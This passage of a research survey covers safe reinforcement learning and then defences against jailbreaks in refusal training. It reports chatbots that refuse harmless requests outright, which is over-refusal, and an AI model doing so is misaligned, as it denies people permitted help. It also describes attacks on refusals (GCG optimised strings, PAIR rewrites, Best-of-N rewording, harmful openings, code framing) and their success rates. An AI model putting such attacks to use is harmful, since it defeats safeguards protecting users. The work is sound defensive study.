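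OpenAI's *Safety Gym*, a summary of the work, calls the Lagrangian methods, which use multipliers, "surprisingly better than CPO" and notes that this overturned an earlier result. CPO likely did worse because it relies on approximate estimates. If it predicts that a step will bring the cost to 20, within the limit, but the true cost is 24, above it, the policy breaks the limit even though CPO calculated the step correctly from its estimates. In *Constrained Proximal Policy Optimization* (2023), CPO broke the limit on all four tasks, and the paper blames approximation errors, as Ray and colleagues had.

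Both methods limit the average cost in a single environment, and the simpler one did it better. Neither trains against a range of environments, so this result isn't evidence against worst-case training.

Making a policy safer can also greatly reduce its reward. On the speed-limit tasks of *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), a successor to Safety Gym, adding a multiplier to PPO cut the cost by 98% and the reward by 45%. Some of the lost reward is unavoidable if the robot was earning it by speeding. The multiplier version also swung around the cost limit more than CPO did, and more of its results were strongly safe or strongly unsafe. A controller that responds to the size and direction of the current violation as well as the accumulated total reduced these swings.

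Multipliers do less well in more recent benchmarks, but CPO does not regain its lead. *Embedding Safety into RL* (2024) compared ten algorithms on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks. Methods based on multipliers generally earned high rewards but had a lot of excess cost during training, and CPO was still unsafe when training ended. The paper's own method, which changes the region CPO searches for each update, earned competitive rewards, finished within the limit and had much less excess cost during training. In *SteinGate* (2026), the multiplier versions of PPO and TRPO stayed above the limit, and a variant of CPO was also above it at times. Both papers introduced a new method, and the older ones may not have been tuned as carefully, so the rankings are less reliable than the shared finding that multipliers can leave a policy over its limit.

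A designer who can't accept an average with occasional disasters could set the limit to zero. Costs are never negative, so an average of zero means that almost no episode has any cost. *SB-TRPO* (2025) set this limit for all ten older methods it tested. But As and colleagues warn that common solvers struggle with a zero limit in practice, and their own failed to meet that limit on a model race car.

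### When the physics changes

A policy that is safe in one environment may not be safe in another. Domain randomisation can include a safety limit by averaging the cost over the random environments, as it already does with the reward. The worst-case version applies the limit to every environment in the uncertainty set $\mathcal{P}$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{p \sim \mathcal{P}}\, C(\pi,p) \le d \qquad \text{or} \qquad \max_{p \in \mathcal{P}} C(\pi,p) \le d.$$

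Suppose the limit is 100 and a robot averages 40 unsafe steps on a dry floor and 160 on a wet one. The robot fails the second condition, but it satisfies the first if the two floors are equally common.

Queeney and colleagues compared several ways of preparing for such changes on five simulated tasks, such as walking, running and swinging up a pole. Every method used the same simple constraint solver. If the current batch of data is within the cost limit, the solver updates the policy to raise reward. Otherwise, it updates the policy to lower cost.

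Their own method, Optimal Transport Perturbations, trains in one normal environment and alters the data afterwards. Suppose the robot's position changed from 1.00 to 1.10 in one recorded step. A small network might alter that change by 2%, making the new position 1.102 or 1.098. One network alters the data to lower the predicted reward and another to raise the predicted cost, with a limit on the average size of the alterations. The policy then learns from the altered outcomes, but the robot never experiences them, so the method doesn't need a simulator with adjustable physics.

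RAMU (Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty) is milder. It considers several possible next states for each recorded step and gives more weight to those with high predicted cost or low predicted reward. If the predicted costs are 10, 10, 20, 30 and 80, RAMU uses a figure between the average, 30, and the maximum, 80. The adversarial method instead replaces the robot's actions in a random 5% or 10% of training steps with actions that raise the cost.

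The tests varied one physical property per robot, such as the length of the walker's torso. In the table, reward and cost are relative to ordinary constrained training.

| Method | Tests within the limit | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary constrained training | 51% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Randomisation of a different property | 55% | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| Randomisation of the tested property | 76% | 1.14 | 0.72 |
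| RAMU | 80% | 1.08 | 0.51 |
| Adversary, 5% of steps | 82% | 1.05 | 0.48 |
| Optimal Transport Perturbations | 87% | 1.06 | 0.34 |
| Adversary, 10% of steps | 88% | 0.95 | 0.28 |

Randomisation earned the most reward but was less safe than every method that gave extra weight to bad outcomes. Its lead on reward is expected, because those methods are designed to trade reward for safety. The two safest methods differed by one point on safety, which is within the noise, but the one with the stronger adversary gave up significantly more reward and had the highest safety costs during training. Those costs would matter on a real robot, though not in a simulator.

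Queeney and colleagues think that randomisation was less safe because it optimises average performance. That is probably part of the explanation, but their experiment doesn't isolate it. Randomisation trained on only the middle half of the range that the tests covered, and on the two running tasks it broke the limit in environments outside that half. Some of the failures may therefore have happened because the training range was too narrow. In the second row of the table, randomising the wrong property barely helped, which shows how much the choice of range matters.

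The choice of constraint solver mattered less than preparation for changed physics. When Queeney and colleagues replaced their solver with a multiplier, the share of tests that met the limit rose from 51% to 62% for ordinary training and from 87% to 92% for their own method, which adds perturbations. During training, however, the multiplier versions were within the limit less often. Under either solver, the perturbations raised the share of tests that met the limit by at least 30 percentage points. A multiplier can enforce a limit on the cost measured in training, but it can't correct for a higher cost after deployment.

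### A penalty where simulators disagree

SPiDR, the method of As and colleagues, corrects the measured cost without training an adversary. It starts from a bound on the cost in the real environment $p^*$:

$$C(\pi,p^*) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\, C(\pi,p_\xi) \;+\; \frac{\gamma L}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}\big[D(p_\xi,p^*)\big].$$

The first term on the right is the average cost over random simulators $p_\xi$, which domain randomisation limits. In the second, $D$ measures how far a simulator's prediction of the next state is from reality, and $L$ is the maximum change in expected future cost per unit of distance between states. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the factor $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ is 99, so small errors at each step can add up to a large difference in total cost.

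Nobody can compute $D$ without data from the real robot. SPiDR replaces it with the disagreement among simulators, and charges the policy for it:

$$\tilde{c}(s,a) = c(s,a) + \kappa\, v(s,a), \qquad v(s,a) = \sum_j \mathrm{Var}(s'_{1,j},\dots,s'_{n,j}).$$

At each step, $n$ simulators with different physics predict the next state from the same state and action, and $v$ is the sum of the variances of their predictions for each component $j$ of the state, such as speed or angle. (As and colleagues write $\lambda$ for $\kappa$.) Suppose four simulators all predict a speed of 1.0 on a straight stretch, but predict 0.2, 0.6, 1.4 and 1.8 in a fast turn. The variance is 0 on the straight and 0.4 in the turn. With $\kappa = 0.5$, this adds 0.2 to the cost of the turn, even if no simulator predicts a crash. Otherwise, the method is ordinary constrained training on the average over random simulators.

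As and colleagues tested SPiDR on a remote-controlled race car and a four-legged robot, with five trials per policy on the car and ten on the robot. Randomisation stayed within the limit in simulation but greatly exceeded it on both real machines, while SPiDR stayed within it on both. SPiDR also did better at the car's task, because the randomised policy drove too fast and often overshot the target. Across six simulated tasks, only SPiDR stayed within the limit every time. Training SPiDR with up to 32 simulators took only slightly longer than training with plain randomisation.

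The comparison with RAMU is less clear. On the four-legged robot, RAMU followed the commands in only 12% of trials and fell in the rest, while SPiDR never fell. But RAMU had trained in a single environment with its default settings, and As and colleagues note that it might have done better with randomisation. In simulation, RAMU and SPiDR did about equally well on tasks from the suite that Queeney and colleagues used, where Optimal Transport Perturbations had beaten RAMU by seven points. So there is no reason here to expect SPiDR to beat a worst-case method on those tasks.

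Two even simpler remedies failed on the race car. Widening the range of one throttle setting from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9 didn't make the randomised policy safe in simulation. Lowering the cost limit during training reduced the violations on the real car, but even a limit of zero didn't prevent them. According to As and colleagues, a lower limit acts like a penalty spread evenly over all states. It makes the policy as cautious on the straight, where the simulators are reliable, as in the turn, where they aren't. This is good evidence that where a penalty applies matters as well as its size.

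SPiDR's guarantee holds only if $\kappa v$ is at least as large as the true error term. Disagreement among simulators is a poor measure of an error they all share. As and colleagues give an example of how such an error can make randomisation unsafe. A robot chooses between two actions, either of which may lead to a state that brings both reward and cost. In every simulator, the first action leads to that state with probability 0.6 and the second with 0.5. In reality, both probabilities are 0.1 higher. If the cost limit corresponds to a probability of 0.6, the first action looks acceptable in simulation but breaks the limit in reality.

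A worst-case method with the same simulators would make the same mistake, because the average and the maximum are equal when the simulators are identical. The mistake arises because the uncertainty set leaves out the real environment. Still, SPiDR can work when the simulators share some errors. In the simulated race car task, the training simulators left out tyre forces and detailed motor behaviour, and SPiDR was the only method that met the limit.

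To choose $\kappa$, As and colleagues recommend starting with a value that makes the penalty about as large as the ordinary cost, then lowering it on the real robot until the measured cost is close to the limit. The first trial is safe only if the starting value is high enough. Later trials are meant to recover performance that an overly cautious policy gives up.

### A drawer that opens safely, or doesn't

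SPiDR appears to have a much larger advantage in the drawer-opening task of Chen and colleagues. The robot arm has to open the drawer by more than 30 cm without pushing its joints too close to their limits. The 14 test conditions include friction, masses and delays beyond the training ranges. Randomised PPO and SPiDR both had a performance score of 99.6%, but randomised PPO exceeded the cost budget of 20 in every episode, while SPiDR stayed within it in 84% of episodes.

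The two methods used the same base algorithm and amount of training, but apparently not the same task. Chen and colleagues list a cost budget and a multiplier among the settings for SPiDR, but neither for randomised PPO, which seems to have trained on reward alone. Nothing in that training would discourage a policy from straining its joints. The gap of 84 points therefore combines the effect of having any safety limit with the effect of the disagreement penalty, and the first could account for most of it. Testing randomised PPO with an ordinary multiplier as well would have separated the two effects.

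In a second task, with a walking humanoid, high scores again didn't ensure safety. When their actions were delayed, the two highest-scoring policies stayed up for the full 20 seconds in only about a quarter of episodes. Even SPiDR went over budget in about one drawer episode in six. Its constraint limits the average cost in training, so individual episodes can still exceed the budget, especially under physics that weren't part of the arm's training.

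## In refusal training, does attack search beat varied prompts?

Neither attack search nor varied prompts is enough alone. In the most direct comparison, a chatbot trained with an attack search still complied with harmful requests in natural-looking prompts, and one trained on varied prompts still complied when requests were randomly reworded. When a request counted as a failure if any attack succeeded, both models failed on 88% of harmful requests. Training with both methods cut this to 36%. Attack search usually beats plain refusal training on a fixed list of requests, especially against computer-optimised strings. Some methods without a search have matched it on particular tests, but results vary a lot between papers.

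### Refusal training, plain and adversarial

Language models read and write text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt $x$, a model assigns each possible reply $y$ a probability $p_\theta(y \mid x)$, the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Plain refusal training is supervised fine-tuning, which means training an existing chatbot further on examples of the right reply. Each harmful request $x$ comes with a refusal $y^+$, and each harmless request $u$ comes with a helpful answer $v$:

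$$\min_\theta \; -\mathbb{E}\,\log p_\theta(y^+ \mid x) \;-\; \mathbb{E}\,\log p_\theta(v \mid u).$$

A reply with probability 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss, and one with probability 0.1 adds 2.3. Without the harmless examples, the model could get a low loss by refusing everything.

Refusal training on a fixed list of requests is average-case training. The risk is a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a harmful answer to a request the model would normally refuse. Researchers measure this risk by the attack success rate (ASR), here the share of attacked requests that end in a harmful reply.

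A token can't change by a small amount as a pixel can, so the usual image attack doesn't carry over to text. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, alter the numbers behind the tokens instead. A model first turns each token into an embedding, which is a list of numbers. In continuous adversarial training (CAT), the inner adversary shifts the embeddings of a harmful request by a small $\delta$ that makes a particular harmful reply $y^-$ more likely. It finds $\delta$ in ten gradient steps, much as PGD does for images. The model then trains on the shifted request:

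$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_\theta(y^+ \mid x+\delta) + \log p_\theta(y^- \mid x+\delta)\big] \;-\; \mathbb{E}\,\log p_\theta(v \mid u).$$

The first term makes the refusal more likely, the second makes the harmful reply less likely, and the third preserves helpful answers. The adversary maximises only the probability of $y^-$, not the whole loss, so this isn't quite a min-max problem. The search takes 20 passes through the network per example, compared with 2,570 for R2D2, an earlier method that searches over actual text.

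Latent adversarial training (LAT) shifts the activations, the numbers that the network's layers pass to one another. The version by Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, rests on the hypothesis that activations represent concepts more abstractly than embeddings do, so training there should reach the source of the bad behaviour. If $a$ stands for the activations on a harmful request, the adversary looks for a $\delta$ of limited size that minimises

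$$-\log p_\theta(y^- \mid a+\delta) \;-\; \log\big(1 - p_\theta(y^+ \mid a+\delta)\big).$$

The model minimises the same expression with $y^+$ and $y^-$ swapped, plus a term for harmless requests. In the refusal experiments, the adversary acts on four layers at once.

### What the search adds

The cleanest test is to turn off the search and change nothing else. Xhonneux and colleagues did this with a variant of CAT that trains on the gap between the log-probabilities of the refusal and the harmful reply. They then attacked the models with GCG, a standard method that adds an optimised string to a request. Training with the search lowered the attack success rate (ASR) from 70% to 17.5% on a small Gemma model and from 25% to 0% on Phi-3-mini. Training without it left the ASR at 67.5% and 27.5%. The test had only 40 requests, so each of these last two results differs from the original model's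 by a single request, and training without the search had essentially no effect.

Even a single-step search worked, with an ASR of 7.5% on Gemma, although it had failed for image classifiers.

Sheshadri and colleagues found a similar benefit on Llama-3-8B when they compared plain refusal training with training against both embedding and latent attacks. Averaged over three training runs, training against these attacks cut the attack success rate from 3.9% to 0.9% for GCG, and from 14.3% to 3.3% for PAIR, in which another language model rewrites the request. It took nine times as much computation and lowered the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 63.9% to 61.3%. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the latent attacks from that of the embedding attacks.

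Some of the best evidence for CAT comes from researchers promoting a competing method. In *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) ran six tests on each of three models, and CAT had a lower attack success rate than plain refusal training in 14 of the 18. On Gemma-7B, for example, GCG attacks succeeded 14.9% of the time against CAT and 54.7% of the time against plain refusal training.

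CAT does less well against fluent rewrites. On Mistral-7B, PAIR succeeded in 43.4% of cases after plain refusal training and 45.7% after CAT. Xhonneux and colleagues found the same weakness in their own tests, where CAT left PAIR's success rate unchanged at 40% on Phi-3-mini and only lowered it from 90% to 77.5% on their Mistral model.

LAT also failed to help in a test tailored to each model. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) suppressed the internal signal that each of three Llama-2-7B models relied on most for refusing. The model with ordinary safety training still refused 20.4% of harmful requests, the latent-trained one 16.9% and the embedding-trained one 38.1%. The difference between the first two is small enough to be chance. Abbas and colleagues used an earlier form of LAT whose adversary doesn't aim at a particular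 harmful reply, so the result may not apply to the version by Sheshadri and colleagues.

### Coverage and search

CAT and LAT train against the worst small shift to each request but average over the requests themselves, just as adversarial training for images averages over pictures. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, argue that researchers have concentrated on the shifts and neglected the requests. They point to models that refuse a harmful request when an optimised string is attached but answer it when it is put in the past tense or another language. Small shifts to the embeddings of an English sentence are unlikely to produce anything like its translation.

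Their argument divides the error of adversarial training into two parts. Let $R$ be the mean worst-case loss over the harmful prompts that people might really write, $R_n$ the same mean over the $n$ training prompts, and $\hat R_n$ the mean loss that the inner adversary actually finds on those training prompts. Then

$$R - \hat R_n \;=\; \underbrace{(R - R_n)}_{\text{poor coverage}} \;+\; \underbrace{(R_n - \hat R_n)}_{\text{poor search}}.$$

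Suppose the adversary finds a loss of 0.2 on the training prompts, where a perfect adversary would find 0.3, and the true loss on real prompts is 1.5. Training has then missed 1.3 of the loss. A perfect search would uncover only 0.1 of that, because the other 1.2 comes from prompts unlike any in the training set.

### Writing prompts to fit a reply

Hu and colleagues' method, Distributional Adversarial Training (DAT), tackles both parts. To improve coverage, they use a diffusion language model. Most language models write from left to right and so produce a reply to a prompt, but a diffusion model can fill in any missing part of a text, including a prompt that would lead to a given reply. They generated 1,000 prompts for each of 100 harmful behaviours and kept the 16 that drew the most harmful replies from the model they were about to train. To improve the search, they applied CAT to these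 prompts:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{y^-}\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{diff}}(x \mid y^-)} \Big[\max_{\delta}\,\big(\log p_\theta(y^- \mid x+\delta) - \log p_\theta(y^+ \mid x+\delta)\big)\Big] + \lambda\, D.$$

Here $p_{\text{diff}}$ is the diffusion model, and $D$ measures how much the trained model's answers to harmless requests differ from the original model's. The weight $\lambda$ is fixed, so $D$ is an ordinary penalty.

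Hu and colleagues also prove a bound on the coverage error. If the worst-case loss always lies between $-M$ and $M$, and the generated prompts differ from real ones by an average of $\varepsilon$ in total variation (the largest difference between the probabilities two distributions assign to the same set of prompts), then the loss on generated prompts is within $2M\varepsilon$ of the loss on real ones. With $M = 5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the losses differ by at most 1. The bound explains why a better generator should help, but it doesn't strictly apply to the experiments, because keeping 16 prompts out of 1,000 changes their distribution. Hu and colleagues also give no estimate of $\varepsilon$.

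### Each half alone, and both together

The most informative experiment trains Llama-3-8B on the generated prompts without any adversary. The table compares this model with models trained with CAT alone, with the combination, and with other methods, on 100 harmful requests from a different collection. "Best-of-N" makes many random rewordings of a request, and "inpainting" uses natural-looking prompts from a diffusion model. In the last column, a request counts as a failure if any attack succeeded, including one that repeats the plain request many times.

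| ASR on Llama-3-8B | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Inpainting | Any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 39% | 30% | 99% | 98% | 100% |
| CAT | 4% | 13% | 0% | 88% | 88% |
| LAT | 9% | 15% | 0% | 94% | 94% |
| Varied prompts, no adversary | 20% | 13% | 88% | 23% | 88% |
| Varied prompts plus CAT (DAT) | 8% | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% |

The model trained with CAT blocked every random rewording but almost no natural-looking prompts, while the model trained on varied prompts did nearly the reverse. For each model, the most effective attack alone broke as many requests as all the attacks together, so each had one dominant weakness and the other attacks broke no further requests.

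Best-of-N is a very demanding test, which helps explain the 88% even after training on 1,600 effective harmful prompts. It makes 1,000 attempts per request, and one harmful reply counts as a failure. If a model gave a harmful reply on only one attempt in 500, and the attempts were independent, it would still fail on about 86% of requests. Average-case training can therefore make harmful replies rare and still leave the model failing on most requests in this test.

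Varied prompts beat attack search on the worst case in the inpainting test, but they had an advantage there because the same generation method produced both the training prompts and the test prompts. Against PAIR, which also produces fluent prompts but by a different method, the two tied at 13%. The inpainting result therefore doesn't show that varied prompts protect better against natural language in general. The simpler method also had some help from a worst-case idea, because Hu and colleagues had selected its prompts for their success against the original model.

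Adding CAT to the varied prompts raised the inpainting ASR from 23% to 32%, but with 100 requests that is only about 1.4 standard errors. The fall from 88% to 36% in the ASR for any attack is much too large to be noise. The comparison with CAT looks fair, since Hu and colleagues tuned the settings for CAT and then reused them for their own method. On the larger Qwen2.5-14B, the ASR for any attack was 93% with CAT and 18% with DAT. They didn't test the varied prompts alone on that model, so the evidence that both halves matter comes from Llama-3-8B.

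Better attack search didn't make up for poor prompt coverage. MixAT, which trains on both text and embedding attacks, still had an inpainting attack success rate (ASR) of 77% on Llama-3-8B and 75% on Qwen. In a separate experiment on Llama-3-8B, increasing coverage from 1 to 16 generated prompts per behaviour lowered DAT's inpainting ASR from 54% to 22%.

### Refusing after a harmful opening

Varied data can also mean varied replies. *Beyond Surface Alignment* and other papers credit *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) with showing that ordinary safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a reply. Once a reply has begun harmfully, the model tends to carry on. The remedy is to train the model to refuse after such an opening:

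$$\min_\theta \; -\mathbb{E}_{x,\,k}\,\log p_\theta\big(y^+ \mid x,\; y^-_{<k}\big).$$

Here $y^-_{<k}$ is the beginning of a harmful reply, cut off at a random point $k$. Training does not search for the most damaging opening. This resembles domain randomisation for robots, except that it varies the length of the opening instead of friction or mass.

*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) also trains without an adversary, working in stages on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. Averaged over three models, this suppressed the 20th to 100th tokens of unsafe replies 2.7 times as strongly as standard training on such pairs.

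### Circuit breakers

Circuit breakers also do without an inner adversary. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, reasoned that jailbreaks differ widely but all have to produce harmful text in the end. They therefore train on the activations that go with harmful text, whatever prompt led to it. If $h_0$ is the original model's activation vector and $h_\theta$ the new model's, the loss is

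$$c_s \max\big(0,\, \cos(h_\theta, h_0)\big)_{\text{harmful text}} \;+\; c_r\, \lVert h_\theta - h_0 \rVert_{\text{harmless text}}.$$

The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The first term turns the activations on harmful text away from their old direction, which disrupts the reply. The second term keeps the activations on harmless text where they were. Training starts with all the weight on the first term and ends with equal weights.

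Averaged over ten tests, circuit breakers lowered the attack success rate from 76.7% to 9.8% on Mistral-7B and from 38.1% to 3.8% on Llama-3-8B. R2D2, which trains against GCG, had a lower rate than circuit breakers on GCG (7.8% against 11.2%) but averaged 31.7%. Circuit breakers did worse in Hu and colleagues' tests, failing on 56% of requests under best-of-N and on 94% under at least one attack. Attackers who adapt to a particular defence have beaten many trained defences. In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn (2024) reached a 100% success rate against circuit breakers by altering embeddings directly, which an ordinary user can't do.

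### Two papers with different rankings

Two later papers each compare several of these methods and also test one of their own. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces DeepRefusal, which trains on harmful openings and also removes the model's main internal refusal signal at random layers and tokens, so the model has to learn to refuse without it. In the table, "code" means an attack that presents the request as a programming task.

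| ASR | Llama-3: GCG | Llama-3: harmful opening | Llama-3: code | Llama-2: GCG | Llama-2: harmful opening | Llama-2: code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 24% | 86.8% | 87.1% | 34% | 30.1% | 49.0% |
| Plain refusal training | 62% | 82.7% | 58.8% | 42% | 64.5% | 0.4% |
| Refusal after a harmful opening | 50% | 3.0% | 46.7% | 20% | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| Circuit breakers | 0% | 0.6% | 45.7% | 24% | 5.4% | 42.1% |
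| LAT | 2% | 0.0% | 49.2% | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| CAT | not tested | not tested | not tested | 14% | 0.2% | 4.4% |
| DeepRefusal | 2% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

On Llama-2, refusal after a harmful opening roughly matched CAT. The two tied on harmful openings, the six-point gap on GCG is within the noise for 100 requests, and the simpler method did better against the code attack. This is a reversal on compute, because the simpler method needs no search during training. But on Llama-3, LAT's ASR under GCG was 2%, compared with 50% for refusal after a harmful opening. Neither LAT nor circuit breakers gave much protection against the code attack on that model, which is probably another failure of coverage.

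DeepRefusal combines varied data with an internal perturbation, as DAT does, and its ablation shows a similar pattern. On Llama-3, the harmful openings alone and the random removal alone each left the GCG success rate at 50%, and together they reduced it to 2%. The perturbation uses a direction that Xie and colleagues calculated in advance, so it requires no search. Yu and colleagues' method works on the same principle. On Llama-3, it did about as well as CAT against GCG (13.3% against 11.8%) and better against PAIR (11.5% against 16.1%), with about a tenth of the computation. If researchers already know which internal change is damaging, they may not need an adversary to find it. But on Mistral-7B, the code attack succeeded against DeepRefusal in 73.5% of cases, compared with 15.4% for circuit breakers.

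DOOR, the method Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) introduce in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, trains a model to refuse after a harmful opening and adds a second term that lowers the probability of the harmful reply relative to the original model. A weighted version emphasizes the tokens that matter most for a refusal, such as "cannot". None of the methods they compare on Llama-3-8B trains refusals by searching for attacks on prompts, embeddings or activations, so the comparison shows how much simpler methods differ from one another.

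| ASR on Llama-3-8B | Long conversation | Harmful opening | GCG | AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.1% | 54.7% | 30.7% | 19.8% |
| Refusal after a harmful opening | 51.1% | 7.1% | 14.3% | 13.6% |
| Circuit breakers | 21.3% | 33.8% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| DOOR | 48.9% | 5.5% | 9.3% | 9.5% |
| Weighted DOOR | 44.7% | 3.4% | 9.3% | 8.8% |

Training on harmful openings helped most against harmful openings and hardly at all in long conversations, where an attacker works up to the request over several turns. Zhao and colleagues suggest this is because the training data contained no such conversations. Circuit breakers did better than both versions of DOOR on every test except the harmful openings.

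That exception is hard to interpret. The ASR for circuit breakers on Llama-3-8B under harmful openings is 33.8% here, 0.6% in Xie and colleagues' tests and 3.3% in the original paper. Requests, openings and the models used to grade the replies can all differ between papers. This 33-point spread is larger than many of the gaps between methods, so a ranking is only informative within a single paper. Even there, researchers have usually put the most effort into their own method.

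## What does attack-driven refusal training cost harmless users?

Attack-driven refusal training can make a model refuse many harmless requests. At two checkpoints, a model trained with R2D2, which keeps updating its attacks during training, blocked every attack but also refused every harmless prompt in a standard test. In another study, training a chatbot on jailbreak prompts raised its refusals of harmless lookalikes from about 20% to about 80%. The increase was similar whether the jailbreak prompts were the hardest ones or a random selection, and adding harmless lookalikes to the training data reversed much of it. These results don't show that the attack search itself causes the extra refusals, because neither study includes a baseline trained to refuse plainly worded harmful requests.

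### Measuring over-refusal

A chatbot that refuses everything has an attack success rate (ASR) of zero, so ASR means little without a measure of over-refusal. Such a chatbot is like the small image networks that gave the same answer for every picture after adversarial training.

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known measure of this cost. It contains 250 safe prompts, 25 for each of ten ways a harmless request can resemble a harmful one. Some use a word with a second meaning ("Where can I buy a can of coke?"), and others ask about violence in video games or the private details of fictional characters. Another 200 prompts are unsafe versions of the same questions, changed as little as possible. For example, killing a Python process becomes killing a person. The unsafe prompts help identify models that do well on the safe ones by answering everything.

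Röttger and colleagues labelled each reply by hand as compliance, full refusal or partial refusal. Partial refusals included replies that refused and then answered anyway. In 2023, Llama 2 with its original system prompt fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partially refused another 21.6%. They concluded that such models react too strongly to particular words.

Over-refusal rates depend heavily on which test researchers use and how they score the replies. In *Please refuse to answer me!* (2026), the same Llama-3-8B model refused 5.2% of the safe XSTest prompts and 67.2% of the prompts in OR-Bench, another collection of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) points out that a classifier built to detect harmful text is unsuitable for measuring over-refusal because it labels unnecessary refusals "safe". Searching replies for typical refusal phrases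 agrees better with human judgement.

A model can be safe without over-refusing. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) audited 21 models and found almost no correlation between how often they refused harmless requests and how often they complied with harmful ones (r = −0.03). One model refused 40.7% of harmless requests and still complied with 11.7% of harmful ones. But the models differ in almost every way, so the correlation doesn't show how more refusal training would affect any one of them.

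### R2D2 from checkpoint to checkpoint

R2D2 comes from *HarmBench* (2024), which also introduced a widely used collection of harmful requests. Its inner adversary is GCG, the attack that adds an optimised string to a request. A new GCG attack on a model with 7 billion parameters takes about 20 minutes, far too long to repeat for every training example, so R2D2 keeps its attacks and improves them a little at a time:

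1. Keep a pool of 180 attacked requests, each paired with the opening of a harmful reply.
2. At each training step, draw eight of them and improve their strings with five rounds of GCG against the current model.
3. Update the model to make the harmful replies less likely and a fixed refusal more likely, while also training it on ordinary conversations.
4. Every 50 steps, reset a fifth of the pool to keep the attacks varied.

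If $x'$ is an attacked request, $y^-$ the harmful reply and $y^+$ the refusal, and $v$ is a good answer to an ordinary prompt $u$, the model's loss is roughly

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\log p_\theta(v \mid u)\;-\;c\;\mathbb{E}\big[\log\big(1-p_\theta(y^-\mid x')\big)+\log p_\theta(y^+\mid x')\big].$$

In the original experiment, GCG succeeded against the R2D2 model 5.9% of the time, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B Chat. The gains were smaller against attacks unlike GCG, such as PAIR. R2D2 scored 6.0 on MT-Bench, a test of general knowledge and conversation, while the comparable Mistral 7B Instruct scored 6.5. *HarmBench* took this as a sign that R2D2 preserves general performance, but MT-Bench isn't designed to test how models respond to harmless requests that sound dangerous.

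In *Dynamic Adversarial Fine-Tuning Reorganizes Refusal Geometry*, Lan, Li and colleagues (2026) followed R2D2 through 500 training steps on Mistral-7B. They generated one set of GCG attacks and replayed it at every checkpoint. At three checkpoints they also generated new attacks with GCG and with AutoDAN, which writes more natural jailbreak prompts. Their baseline was the same model trained only on general conversations. The XSTest figures cover the safe prompts and include partial refusals.

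| | Step 50 | Step 100 | Step 250 | Step 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2: ASR, fixed GCG attacks | 0% | 0% | 3.5% | 25.0% |
| R2D2: ASR, new GCG attacks | 0% | not tested | 41.5% | 61.3% |
| R2D2: ASR, new AutoDAN attacks | 0% | not tested | 15.8% | 27.0% |
| R2D2: XSTest refusals | 100% | 100% | 66.4% | 22.8% |
| General chat training: ASR, fixed GCG attacks | 50.5% | 57.0% | 58.8% | 57.8% |
| General chat training: XSTest refusals | 6.4% | 8.0% | 7.6% | 7.6% |

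None of these checkpoints was both secure and useful. At step 50, the model also refused all 60 requests in a separate harmless set, which included everyday questions, writing and coding. This is probably because refusing everything is the quickest way to lower the loss on attacked requests, and the ordinary conversations take longer to correct it.

By step 500 the model refused 13% of the 60 prompts. Three annotators judged 25% of its replies clearly helpful, compared with 22% for the baseline, so the two were about equally helpful on this small test. The main remaining drawback was the extra refusals.

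At step 250, attacks from the fixed set succeeded in 3.5% of cases, while new GCG attacks succeeded in 41.5%. Many image defences had also looked robust because they were tested on fixed attacks.

The 61.3% is also far above the 5.9% in *HarmBench*, although both runs lasted 500 steps and started from the same base model. Lan and colleagues trained only a small set of added parameters and gave the two refusal terms half as much weight as the ordinary conversations ($c = 0.5$), whereas *HarmBench* describes an unweighted sum. These differences may explain part of the gap. The 61.3% comes from a single training run on one model, so it is poor evidence of how R2D2 usually performs.

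One experiment suggests that robustness and over-refusal were closely linked. When Lan and colleagues removed three directions from one layer's activations at step 500, ASR on the fixed attacks fell from 25% to 0%, but XSTest refusals rose from 22.8% to 96.8% and the share of clearly helpful replies fell from 25% to 3%. At step 50 the same operation stopped all the refusals, but every reply in the 60-prompt test became empty or nonsensical, so the XSTest refusal rate alone would have been misleading.

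None of this compares R2D2 with simple refusal training, because the baseline was trained without refusal examples. A high ASR is expected from a model trained only to chat. A better control would keep R2D2's losses but leave out the attack strings, as an earlier experiment did for continuous adversarial training. The closest available figures come from a different setup in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026), where a model that had learned a fixed refusal from ordinary fine-tuning refused 9.2% of the safe XSTest prompts and 76.0% of the unsafe ones. Simple refusal training therefore doesn't have to make a model refuse everything, but the model can still fail to refuse many harmful requests.

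### Training on the hardest prompts

Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, come closer to separating the worst-case part of the training from the rest. They took 5,000 jailbreak prompts, drew 64 replies to each from the model they were about to train, and had three classifiers vote on whether each reply was harmful. A prompt's hardness is the share of harmful replies:

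$$h(x) = \frac{\text{number of harmful replies to } x}{64}.$$

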